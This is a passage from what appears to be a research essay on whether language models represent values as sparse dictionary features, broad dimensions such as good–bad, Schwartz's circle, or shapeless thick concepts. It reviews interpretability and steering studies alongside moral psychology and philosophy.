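Pluralists, who think morality has several independent sources, are unconvinced. SPSP also published a reply asking whether a theory that reduces every moral construct to harm is too good to be true. The Psychologist's *Morals and harm* (2016) includes a letter objecting to the claim that debates about abortion depend on whether a fetus feels pain, because most are about principles, such as the woman's rights. A defender of the theory could say that each side sees a different victim. But if a defiled soul or a weakened nation can also be a victim, it is hard to think of a wrong without one, and "how harmful was it?" may become another way of asking "how wrong was it?" Schein and Gray themselves hold that causation runs both ways, since judging an act wrong makes people see harm in it. A correlation between ratings of harm and wrongness therefore can't show that harm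 comes first.

The order matters less for a dictionary, because very different wrongs would share one graded quantity either way. The directions for the foundations should then have a large common component, and removing it from a model's activations should make the model rate treason and sacrilege, as well as assault, as less wrong. Moral content could still vary endlessly. Schein and Gray compare harm to a sheet of paper that can be folded into any number of origami shapes, so a dictionary might contain thousands of narrow moral features that all share this component. One graded quantity may also be too few. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, 2022) adds two kinds of feeling to perceived harm: gut arousal, and appraisals of the act, such as how disgusting it is.

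### Good and bad as the first dimension of meaning

A similar, older claim is that a few broad dimensions carry most of meaning in general. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) recount in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that ratings of hundreds of words on dozens of scales could be reduced to three dimensions with surprisingly little loss of information. The same three appeared in many countries: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

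The usual tool for such reductions is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction, or component, explains a share of the total variance.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for Osgood's structure in the middle layers of two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used ratings of 360 words on 32 scales from a survey of 1,750 Americans. To get a direction for each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as milder and stronger variants of good–terrible, and averaged the differences between the activations of the two words in each pair. On every scale, the words' positions along the direction correlated with their human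 ratings, with correlations between 0.3 and just over 0.8.

The 32 directions also overlapped. The first three components explained over 45% of their variance in the small model and over 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% (3/32) if the directions had all been at right angles and equally long. The first component corresponded closely to good versus bad. When Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word along one direction, the model's ratings of that word on other scales also shifted, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. Pushing "piano" towards beautiful, for example, should also make the model more likely to call it soft. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much smaller in the large model.

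This is good evidence that evaluation affects the representation of many concepts that have little to do with ethics, but weaker evidence that a few dimensions are enough. In the large model, the first three components left up to two thirds of the variance among only 32 scales unexplained. Some of that is probably noise, since ten word pairs give only a rough estimate of a direction, but some of it may be what distinguishes "true" from "safe" and both from "beautiful". The data also don't determine what the dimensions should be called. *Ousiometrics* (2021) argues that power and danger describe the meanings of words better than Osgood's axes do. A plane that contains good–bad and strong–weak also contains every diagonal between them, and a dictionary could put its features on any of these lines.

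### Valence among emotions

Research on emotion concepts applies this idea to something closer to a model's preferences. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text. The first component of the resulting vectors explained 26% of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. On the 45 emotions with human ratings, it correlated at 0.81 with valence, meaning how pleasant an emotion is. The second component explained 15% of the variance and correlated at 0.66 with arousal, or intensity.

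They then asked the model which activity it preferred in each of many pairs, and used its choices to compute Elo scores for 64 activities, as chess ratings are computed from wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The model tended to prefer activities that more strongly activated the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71) and to disfavor those that more strongly activated "hostile" (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion closely followed that emotion's correlation with preference.

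One would expect that pattern if the model's stated preferences drew on a single good–bad signal. But the experiment doesn't isolate such a signal, because each emotion's direction contains much besides valence. To isolate it, one would have to steer along the valence component alone, and then along what remains of "blissful" and "hostile" after removing that component.

Other researchers have found the valence component in more models. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), the first component had a median correlation of 0.90 with human valence ratings across 21 combinations of model and source material, though a high correlation is easy to get with only six emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) replicated the finding in two open models, but the direction changed from layer to layer and depended on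 which model had written the stories. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) applied the same kind of method to 20 other concepts and got a working axis for every one, so being able to extract a valence axis doesn't make valence special. Valence does stand out as the first component among emotions, but only after researchers have averaged away nearly everything that isn't emotion.

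### Must values be low-dimensional to be learnable?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human values can be inferred from behaviour only if they are low-dimensional. Its premise is that evolution could influence motivation only through a few narrow channels in the brain, so small genetic changes could alter behaviour. If behaviour depends on only a few quantities, an observer may be able to infer them from a feasible number of examples.

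The post bases its numbers on a result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about learning to imitate an expert. Suppose that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features of a situation. Then the learner will, with probability at least 1 − δ, do almost as well as the expert, falling short by at most ε, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

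Here γ is the discount factor, which determines how far ahead the expert looks. With the post's settings of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Horizon | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that learning complex values would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, which is hopeless, and that low-dimensional values would cut this by a factor of about 200. But the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which the post treats as the minimum. A cleverer learner might need far fewer. Even when k is 10, the formula gives 120 million. People form a fair idea of a colleague's values in a few months, from far fewer observations than that, so the formula can't be a good guide to how many are necessary.

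Sparsity can also reduce the amount of data needed to learn values. In many statistical problems where only a few of the possible features matter, say ten of a thousand, the data required grows roughly in proportion to the number that matter and only with the logarithm of the total. Values that are sparse in a long list could therefore be about as learnable as values with few dimensions, so learnability isn't a reason to favour broad dimensions over a dictionary.

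Commenters on the post also object that even if one direction in a model measures how good something is, and takes few numbers to write down, it works only because the rest of the model already represents goodness. A model might have a single direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could use it to explain elephants to an alien. Another objection is that simple rewards in the brain don't guarantee simple values, since people also learn their values from complicated experience over a lifetime.

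*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes a test in which a person makes value-related choices between pairs of options, and researchers measure how well a model predicts further choices as the number of comparisons grows. According to the post, if values have k dimensions, improvement should tail off somewhere between k log k and k² comparisons, up to a constant factor. It suggests about 150 comparisons for ten dimensions. Because the constant is unknown, it would be hard to count tailing off at 50 or 500 comparisons as evidence against the idea.

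Research on personalising chatbots suggests what such curves look like, although it concerns which answers users like and not their moral values. *P-GenRM* (2026) predicted users' choices with 60% accuracy from one comparison per user, 65% from two, and 73% from both three and four, the largest number tested. By contrast, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that a model trained only on one user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Much of the difference probably comes from what the predictor has already learned from data on other people. *LoRe* (2025) explicitly learns a small set of reward functions from many users and describes each new user as a weighted mixture of them, so a few examples are enough to set the weights.

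An early bend in the curve would therefore reflect only how people differ from one another, as the factors in a questionnaire do. The test also can't tell broad dimensions from separate parts, because if someone's choices depend on six moral foundations, there are only six weights to learn.

### Compressing the values that Claude expresses

The largest attempt to reduce a long list of values to a few dimensions used a chatbot's responses. *Values in the Wild* (2025) examined anonymised conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and listed 3,307 values expressed in its responses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reduced that list to four axes.

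The researchers grouped values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task, divided equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude labelled each value as present or absent in each conversation. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, the researchers looked for values that tended to appear together.

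| Axis | Typical values at one end | Typical values at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–Caution | accommodation, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth–Rigor | encouragement, positive framing | accuracy, transparency |
| Depth–Brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance |
| Candor–Execution | honesty, intellectual humility | results orientation, optimization |

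The axes pick up real differences between models. For example, Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and depth, and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference and warmth. But these leanings are small, at most about a quarter of the standard deviation across conversations.

Together the four axes explain 15% of the variation. If the 339 values had been unrelated and equally variable, four axes would have explained just over 1%, so expressed values do have some broad structure. But the axes still miss 85% of the variation, which is a lot, and as The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out, the 15% is a share of what remained after the controls. Those controls had already removed whatever depended on the task, the topic or the user's own values, so the study gives little idea of how well four axes would describe values as they change with circumstances.

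Compressing values into a few axes also merges some that a reader might want to keep apart. Transparency contributes to the rigor end of one axis and the candor end of another, so a high score on either doesn't show whether transparency was present. A middle score is also ambiguous, because a response that is both warm and rigorous can score the same as one that is neither. The Decoder notes that depth and brevity, or candor and execution, could appear in the same conversation.

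A small share of the variation might still matter a lot for behaviour. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites an experiment on activations in which four components, which also accounted for about 15% of the variance, reproduced nearly all of the effect of training a model on human preferences. Anthropic's study has no comparable test, because it measured labels on finished text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned those labels, so some values may appear together because it associates them.

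The axes also depend on what the researchers allowed to vary. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to the values expressed by 33 models, each run with 21 prompts that gave it different outlooks, and obtained five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Risk-taking looks like the opposite of caution, but none of the five resembles warmth or brevity. Neither set contains an axis from good to bad, which is the first one Osgood's work would lead us to look for. Its absence is unsurprising, since most items on a list of values are things that someone considers good.

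### Dense features, or one signal in many features

If a few broad dimensions carry most of what people value, and a model represents values the same way, a dictionary might contain those dimensions as dense features. Values would then be sparse in the *short list* sense, but they would lack the rarity that superposition and dictionary learning depend on.

A good–bad dimension would probably take up two features, one for each end, because feature strengths can't be negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found many pairs of features with almost exactly opposite directions among the dense features of several dictionaries. The paper also tested whether the density is an artifact of training. The researchers removed the space spanned by the dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. A new dictionary trained on what was left had far fewer dense features.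 Removing the space spanned by an equal number of non-dense features didn't have this effect, which indicates that the density comes from the model's activations.

So dictionaries can represent dense signals. But the kinds of dense feature the paper identifies track things like a token's position in a sentence, its part of speech and the model's uncertainty about the next word, and none tracks good and bad. One pair reconstructs most of the first principal component of the activations, and its meaning is unclear. This is only weak evidence against a dense value feature, because the researchers weren't looking for one, the model was small, and they could explain fewer than half of the dense features they found.

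Some dense features had no fixed meaning. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Steering with such pairs pushed the model towards whichever topic the feature had tracked in that text. When a judge compared the results with examples from other texts, it usually couldn't tell which feature they matched. A feature that is active throughout a story about cruelty might likewise be tracking whatever the current topic is.

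The other possibility is that a dictionary represents the good–bad dimension without having a feature for it. Let v be a direction of length one that runs from bad to good. The position of the rebuilt activation along v is

$$v \cdot \hat{x} = v \cdot c + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(v \cdot d_i)$$

Each feature contributes its strength multiplied by the overlap between its direction and v. Suppose a feature for cruelty to animals has an overlap of −0.6 and a feature for rescue has an overlap of 0.5. If a sentence activates them at strengths of 2 and 1, they add −1.2 + 0.5 = −0.7, so the sentence scores as somewhat bad. The good–bad dimension could be spread over thousands of narrow features in this way, and someone reading their labels would never find it.

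A sparsity penalty somewhat favors this arrangement, because a separate good–bad feature would add to the penalty on almost every sentence, while features that are active anyway can carry the signal and add little. To test for it, a researcher could measure how much each feature overlaps with v, subtract that part from every feature's direction, and see whether the model's judgments of theft, treason and cruelty weaken together.

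## The view that values form a continuous circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that values lie on a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. This structure accounts for conflicts between two good things, which a single scale from good to bad doesn't explain. Someone who leaves a safe job to travel and someone who keeps it to look after a parent are each pursuing something valuable, yet it is hard to do both. Because a circle fits in two dimensions, this view is close to the one that explains values by a few broad dimensions. But it also holds that values are spread all the way round the circle, and that the boundaries between neighbouring values are drawn partly for convenience.

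### Schwartz's theory

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. This covers more than morality, since pleasure and success count too. The theory has ten values, most of which belong to one of four groups:

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
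| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (the welfare of people close to us), universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) | Self-enhancement |

The tenth value, hedonism, falls between openness to change and self-enhancement. The order comes from the consequences of acting on each value. Pursuing one's own success tends to hinder helping others, and pursuing novelty undermines old customs. Tradition and conformity are neighbours because both involve submitting to other people's expectations.

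The circle also predicts how values correlate with other variables. If voting for the left correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security, the correlations should fall steadily from universalism to security in both directions around the circle.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which have found this structure in samples from 67 nations. Researchers ask people how important various goals are to them, or how much they resemble a person with those goals. The researchers then map the items, placing two close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. In 18 countries, local researchers added items they thought the survey might be missing, but these didn't reveal any further basic values.

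Schwartz never claimed that there are exactly ten values. In 1992 he called the partition of the circle "arbitrary", and a later paper compared the circle to the continuum of colours. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. They split universalism, for instance, into concern for all people, protection of nature, and tolerance. They tested the new list on 6,059 people in ten countries, using 57 short descriptions of people, and dropped nine descriptions that fitted poorly.

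In 12 of the 15 samples, at least 17 of the 19 values occupied a region of their own on the map. The regions also combined into the four broad groups in every sample, and into the original ten values in 13. One would expect this of a continuum, which can be divided coarsely or finely. However, benevolence and universalism appeared in the reverse of the order the theory predicted in all 15 samples, and Schwartz and colleagues note that the distances between neighbouring values may not be equal.

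Some divisions are still more useful than others. In an Italian sample, older people cared more about nature than younger people did (a correlation of 0.26) but less about tolerance (−0.13). A single universalism score would hide this difference. The boundaries between values are therefore a matter of convenience, like the boundary between red and orange. People could have drawn them elsewhere, but they still mark useful distinctions.

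### Why a list seems a poor fit

Suppose that a model represents values as a circle in a plane of its activation space, with each text about values at some angle. A dictionary with four features, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, could represent a text at 27° with strengths of 0.89 and 0.45 on the first two. A dictionary with twenty features, one every 18°, could represent the same text with its two nearest features, at about 0.51 each. Both reconstructions are perfect and use two features. As with other curved structures, the features that training produces would depend on the dictionary's size and sparsity penalty, not on where one value ends and the next begins.

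So a continuum is compatible with sparsity in the *few at once* sense, and even with a short list. But if values form a continuum, the items on the list can't be the units values are made of. A feature labelled "benevolence" might be centred halfway between benevolence and universalism, and another dictionary trained on the same activations might put the centre somewhere else.

The survey maps, like the factors behind the moral foundations, describe differences between people, so they don't show whether a model has such a circle. For example, people who prize novelty tend to care less about tradition, but a story about a wedding could easily involve both.

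### The circle among steering directions

The most direct test is in *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026), which uses 26,428 examples for 20 values, the 19 above plus objectivity. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses the value, and a neutral answer. Most of the questions and value-expressing answers come from arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values, while a language model wrote the neutral answers. In a manual check of 100 of these, 89 were valid. The researchers drew 200 examples per value and used 90% of them to find a direction for that value.

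Twenty values on a circle are 18° apart. If two values are k steps apart by the shorter way round, the theory's prediction for the cosine similarity of their directions is

$$T = \cos(k \times 18^\circ)$$

Stimulation and tradition, for example, are 8 steps apart one way around the circle and 12 the other. The angle between them is 8 × 18° = 144°, so their predicted similarity is −0.81. Tradition and its neighbour, conformity to rules, should have a similarity of 0.95, and values five steps apart should have a similarity of 0.

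For each method of finding directions, the researchers subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one and computed the similarity of all 190 pairs. They calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and the predictions, which is 1 if the pairs come in the predicted order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Source of the directions | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base |
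|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations on the value-laden answers | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Mean difference between value-laden and neutral answers | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| The same difference, computed with sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Training a direction to change the output (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

The circle appears in the base models, but only roughly. A correlation of 0.51 corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in similarity. The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻¹³, but that treats the 190 pairs as independent when they come from only 20 directions. Shuffling the order of the values many times and recomputing the correlation each time would be a fairer test. On the other hand, even a model that matched the survey data perfectly would score below 1, because the target assumes equal steps around the circle and puts benevolence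 and universalism in the opposite order from the survey data.

Part of the correlation may come from the labels. Crowdworkers could assign several values to one argument, and about 9,300 arguments yielded 25,517 examples, an average of nearly three values per argument. If arguments for benevolence often express universalism too, the two directions will be similar whether or not the model represents the values as neighbours. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, which then made up about half the data, the correlations on the base version of Qwen fell to 0.32 for the mean difference and 0.31 for sparse features. The correlation for raw activations also fell, to 0.12, and they attribute the decline to the change of sample. But overlapping labels would inflate the raw correlation too, so its fall doesn't show which explanation is right.

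The trained directions steer nearly as well without forming a circle. One of the three methods raised the rate at which Qwen chose the value-laden answer by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 for sparse features and 11.7 for the mean difference. Evidently many directions can push a model towards an answer, and most of them needn't reflect how it represents the value.

With the mean difference, the correlation also rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter model. Instruction tuning lowered it for every method. Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as a drift away from human value geometry, but the change is in how the model represents answers about values, so a model could lose some of the circular structure and still behave better.

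### How separate features can add up to a circle

Sparse features preserved the circle best on Qwen, though one would expect them to blur it if a list is a poor fit for a continuum. This advantage isn't robust. The researchers repeated the comparison on both base models with fresh examples, with paraphrased ones, and with the set that favoured single-label arguments. Including the original runs, the mean difference scored higher than sparse features in six of eight comparisons. Its score on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.50 in one comparison and 0.37 in another, a bigger gap than the one between the two methods on Qwen. The safer conclusion is that using a dictionary doesn't destroy the circle.

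How the sparse directions are built helps explain this. The researchers ran each answer's activation through a TopK autoencoder, but used the feature strengths from before the step that keeps only the strongest. They discarded features that were too rare or that value-laden and neutral answers shared, then took the difference between the average strengths for the two kinds of answer. The direction for one value is therefore a weighted sum of potentially very many features. The procedure doesn't require any single feature to stand for benevolence, let alone for a position on the circle.

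In fact, completely separate features can produce a perfect circle. Imagine twenty features at right angles to one another, each for a topic, such as charity, human rights, exams or weddings. Number them around a ring, and suppose that each value's direction is the sum of ten consecutive topics, starting one topic later for each successive value. Two neighbouring values then share nine topics, values five steps apart share five, and opposites share none. After we subtract the average direction, the similarity of two values k steps apart is

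$$1 - \frac{k}{5}$$

This falls from 0.8 for neighbours to 0 at five steps and −1 for opposites. The rank correlation with Schwartz's circle would be exactly 1, even though every feature is a discrete topic rather than a value.

The circle in *Steering Geometry* could therefore come from the features that values share, the angles between those features, or both. It is compatible with values consisting of separable parts, so it doesn't show that they are continuous at every level. To find out where the circle comes from, one would need to list the features behind each value and count how many it shares with its neighbours and how many with its opposites. If shared topics explain the pattern, removing them should disrupt the circle.

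*Steering Geometry* also includes a smaller test on the moral foundations. For directions built from activation differences, foundations in the same traditional group (individualizing or binding) were slightly more similar than those in different groups, by 0.04 to 0.10 in cosine similarity. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that fairness was closer to authority than to care. The two results may be consistent, because *Steering Geometry* splits fairness into equality, which it groups with care, and proportionality, which it groups with authority.

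### When opposites point the same way

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) had earlier found less opposition between values. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, they trained a probe for each of Schwartz's ten values and used its direction for steering. Their main concern was that a probe might learn something other than the value. When they asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value of security, 22 of the 25 most common words in the security texts, including "digital" and "financial", were rare in the others. A probe trained on these texts would partly detect the topic of online banking. So they had GPT-4o rewrite each text to express the opposite value while keeping the scene and sentence structure, which reduced the number of such words from 22 to 8, including "safe" and "secure".

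The resulting directions steered a Llama model towards the chosen value even when it was prompted to play someone who rejected that value. In a middle layer, values within each of Schwartz's four groups tended to have similar directions, but so did some opposed values, notably security and self-direction. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model represents values in a way that partly conflicts with how people understand them.

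A more mundane explanation is that the ten directions share a good–bad dimension. Each direction separates texts in which someone upholds a value from texts in which someone goes against it, so if upholding a value generally reads as good, every direction will contain some of that dimension. Suppose security is (3, 1) and self-direction is (3, −1), where the first number is the shared part. Their cosine similarity is 0.8. Without the shared part, they are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their similarity is −1. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average direction before comparing, which removes the shared part, whereas Jin and colleagues report similarities without this subtraction.

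Both ways of measuring are valid. Subtracting the average shows how values differ from one another. The plain similarity is a better guide to what happens when someone adds the whole direction to a model's activations. In this example, that would push the model towards self-direction as well as security.

### What happens to the other values

*Steering Geometry* tested such side effects by steering models towards each value in turn and measuring how much more often they chose the value-laden answer for each of the other 19. The researchers then subtracted each direction's average effect and each value's average shift, because some directions have strong effects on everything and some values are easy to shift. For the four methods based on activation differences, including sparse features, the remaining effect tended to decline with distance around the circle. The rank correlations between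 distance and decline were 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. For the trained directions, the correlations were 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and negative on Llama.

The paper summarises this as steering lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but because the averages have been subtracted, a "suppressed" value may only have risen by less than average. If steering towards achievement raised power by 8 points, benevolence by 2 and the typical value by 5, the adjusted effects would be +3 for power and −3 for benevolence. Also, across 14 combinations of method and model, this transfer correlated only slightly more strongly with how well a method's directions matched the circle (0.84) than with how well the method steered its target (0.78).

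These experiments add up many features at a time, but Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one at a time in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* They had two small instruction-tuned models play characters with different jobs and personalities and answer a yes-or-no questionnaire on 17 values. They also picked 25 sparse features that were highly active on the words "your values" in the prompt, and multiplied each in turn by 100. An algorithm used the answers to infer a causal graph, with arrows from values to the values they influence.

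For comparison, GPT-4o drew a graph based on Schwartz's theory. On new characters and questions, the researchers checked how often a value changed when a graph implied that it should, and how often the remaining values changed:

| Model and method | Inferred graph: implied / other | GPT-4o's graph: implied / other |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, character | 69% / 56% | 51% / 60% |
| Gemma-2B, one feature | 57% / 51% | 43% / 53% |
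| Llama3-8B, character | 57% / 47% | 45% / 50% |
| Llama3-8B, one feature | 74% / 46% | 49% / 55% |

The values that GPT-4o's graph predicted would change did so less often than the rest. Kang and colleagues infer that the models' values are structured differently from human values. This is weak evidence against the circle, because Schwartz's theory describes compatibility and conflict between values, not causation, so the graph's causal arrows came from GPT-4o. Several of the 17 "values", such as anxiety disorder and social cynicism, are also not on the circle.

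Amplifying one feature changed about four of the 17 values on average, while playing a character changed 15 in Gemma and 8 in Llama. So individual features tended to affect several values, but not all of them. If values form a circle, the values that one feature raises should be neighbours, and any that it lowers should be on the opposite side. This questionnaire can't test that, and multiplying a feature by 100 takes the model far from its normal operation.

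### Does the circle help to classify values in text?

If values form a continuum, labelling mistakes should also tend to fall on adjacent values, because texts near a boundary are easy to put on the wrong side. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. The models agreed with the reference label 68% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they chose an adjacent value in 51% of cases and an opposite value in 6%. Shuffling their wrong answers would give 24% and 11%. Two people independently labelled each text and chose the same value for only 62% of them, even though the selection favoured texts on which two other models had agreed.

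Blurred boundaries alone don't explain why the models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. Blurring should cause mistakes in both directions, as it did for stimulation and hedonism. According to Chetvergov and colleagues, the models tended to reduce a concern for everyone to care between individuals. They seem to treat benevolence as a broad category that includes much of neighbouring universalism, which is more like a hierarchy than a circle.

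Adding information about the circle also does little to improve a classifier. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained a small language model to detect the 19 values in sentences, with an extra penalty for guesses far from the correct value on the circle. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its assigned labels that were correct with the share of correct labels it found, rose from 0.293 to 0.296. A penalty based on a random ordering of the values gave 0.295.

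They had more success applying the circle afterwards, when turning the classifier's probabilities into a set of labels. Their procedure favours pairs of neighbours and penalises pairs of opposites. It changed the labels of about 2.5% of sentences and made the labels more coherent, while random orderings had almost no effect. But the measure of coherence is based on Schwartz's circle, so the procedure has a built-in advantage. Accuracy, which doesn't depend on the circle, stayed the same.

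The circle contributes so little partly because most sentences don't contain two values to relate. In the training data that Yeste and Rosso used, annotators found no value in about half of the 44,758 sentences and more than one in only 6%. People can therefore describe most sentences with at most one value, even if the values have no sharp boundaries between them. The arguments in *Steering Geometry*, which are longer, had nearly three values each, so how sparse values look in the *few at once* sense depends partly on how much text is labeled at a time.

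## The view that value concepts follow no fixed pattern of features

The three views so far differ on how many values there are and how sharply they divide, but on all of them a value has something recognisable in common across situations. Some philosophers doubt this. A surgeon may cause the same pain as a torturer without being cruel, and a joke that comforts one mourner may wound another. If cruel acts share only the moral verdict that they are cruel, someone could list every feature for pain, tears and laughter and still have no rule for telling which acts are cruel.

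Much of this view concerns whether anyone can define cruelty without using moral words, which is a different question from whether dictionary methods can find values. The part about how considerations combine applies directly to dictionaries, because a sum of features is a poor model of considerations that change one another's significance.

### Thick concepts and the outsider

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams gave the name "thick" to concepts that both evaluate and describe, such as "courageous" and "cruel". When we call someone courageous, we praise them and also say that they faced a risk. "Good" and "wrong" are thin, because they evaluate without saying much about what a thing is like. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Williams held that the facts guide how we use thick concepts, and that these concepts guide action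 because they typically indicate a reason to do something.

On a view like the one R. M. Hare held, a thick concept is just a description with a thin evaluation attached. "Tactful", for example, picks out acts with some describable property and expresses approval of them for having it. The equivalent in a language model would be a few descriptive features plus some movement along the good–bad dimension.

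John McDowell argues against the view that a description settles when a thick word applies. He imagines an outsider who neither shares the outlook of the people who use the word nor tries to enter into it. If a description settled whom a community calls chaste, the outsider could work it out by watching, and then predict whom the community will call chaste next, without any idea of why chastity matters to them. McDowell finds this implausible and concludes that no such description need exist. Hare thought the outsider could succeed by noticing how new cases resemble old ones.

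Language models use "chaste" competently after training only on text, but this is compatible with either position because the models are hardly outsiders in McDowell's sense. Their training text includes sermons, novels and gossip about chastity, along with the reasons people gave for caring about it. Williams thought that an anthropologist need only "grasp imaginatively" the point of such a word, and a model might get something equivalent from that text.

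*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) also gives a reason to doubt that values have separate features. Suppose that kindness is proper attention to other people's feelings. Sometimes the important fact is that one person has a right to something, even though another will be upset. To always act rightly, a kind person must notice rights as well as feelings, and we would otherwise call noticing rights fairness. Any two such considerations can arise together, so McDowell concludes that the virtues "are not a batch of independent sensitivities". He thinks there is one complex sensitivity, and we use the names of the virtues to sort its results.

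The argument depends on the premise that a genuine virtue never leads to wrong action. Without that premise, we can say that letting a tearful student resit an exam was kind but unfair, which is how people ordinarily talk. A model learns from ordinary talk, so it could easily represent kindness and fairness separately even if McDowell is right about virtue.

### What the shapelessness thesis claims

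Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* gives the most careful statement of the thesis that philosophers have drawn from McDowell. The thesis is that the things an evaluative term correctly applies to share no real similarity that could be specified in non-evaluative terms that make sense on their own. One example Väyrynen quotes is Margaret Little's list of ways to be cruel, which includes kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt, and forgetting to send a party invitation. According to Little, only the concept of cruelty lets us say what these have in common and why the pain of a spinal tap is different. In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing to share chocolate with a child is cruel, but it can be kind if it protects the child's teeth. If someone has just hurt the child's feelings, though, sharing may be kinder.

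Nearly everyone in this debate accepts supervenience, the claim that two acts cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. McDowell points out that this doesn't guarantee that cruel acts share a non-moral pattern. If a lottery permanently assigned the label "cruel" or "not cruel" to every possible act, acts that were exactly alike would always get the same label, yet the acts labelled cruel would have nothing else in common.

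The shapelessness thesis is a strong claim, because even a pattern too complicated to put into words would make it false. Väyrynen also finds no direct argument for the thesis in the literature. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that, for all we know, it is true. The thesis appeals mainly because it would explain why the outsider fails.

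Väyrynen thinks the more general fact that many terms have no equivalent in other words explains this equally well. Philosophers have struggled to analyse even "horse" and "red", and one seems to need the concept of pain to say which things are painful. None of these terms is evaluative, so the outsider's trouble with "cruel" may have nothing to do with values.

Even if value concepts follow no fixed pattern of features, dictionary methods have already coped with the same problem elsewhere. A missing bracket, a misspelled variable and a loop that runs once too often share no string of characters, and whether a line of code is a bug depends partly on what the programmer wanted. Templeton and colleagues nevertheless used a dictionary to find a feature for bugs in code, a single direction that the model had learned without a definition of a bug.

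### Holism about reasons

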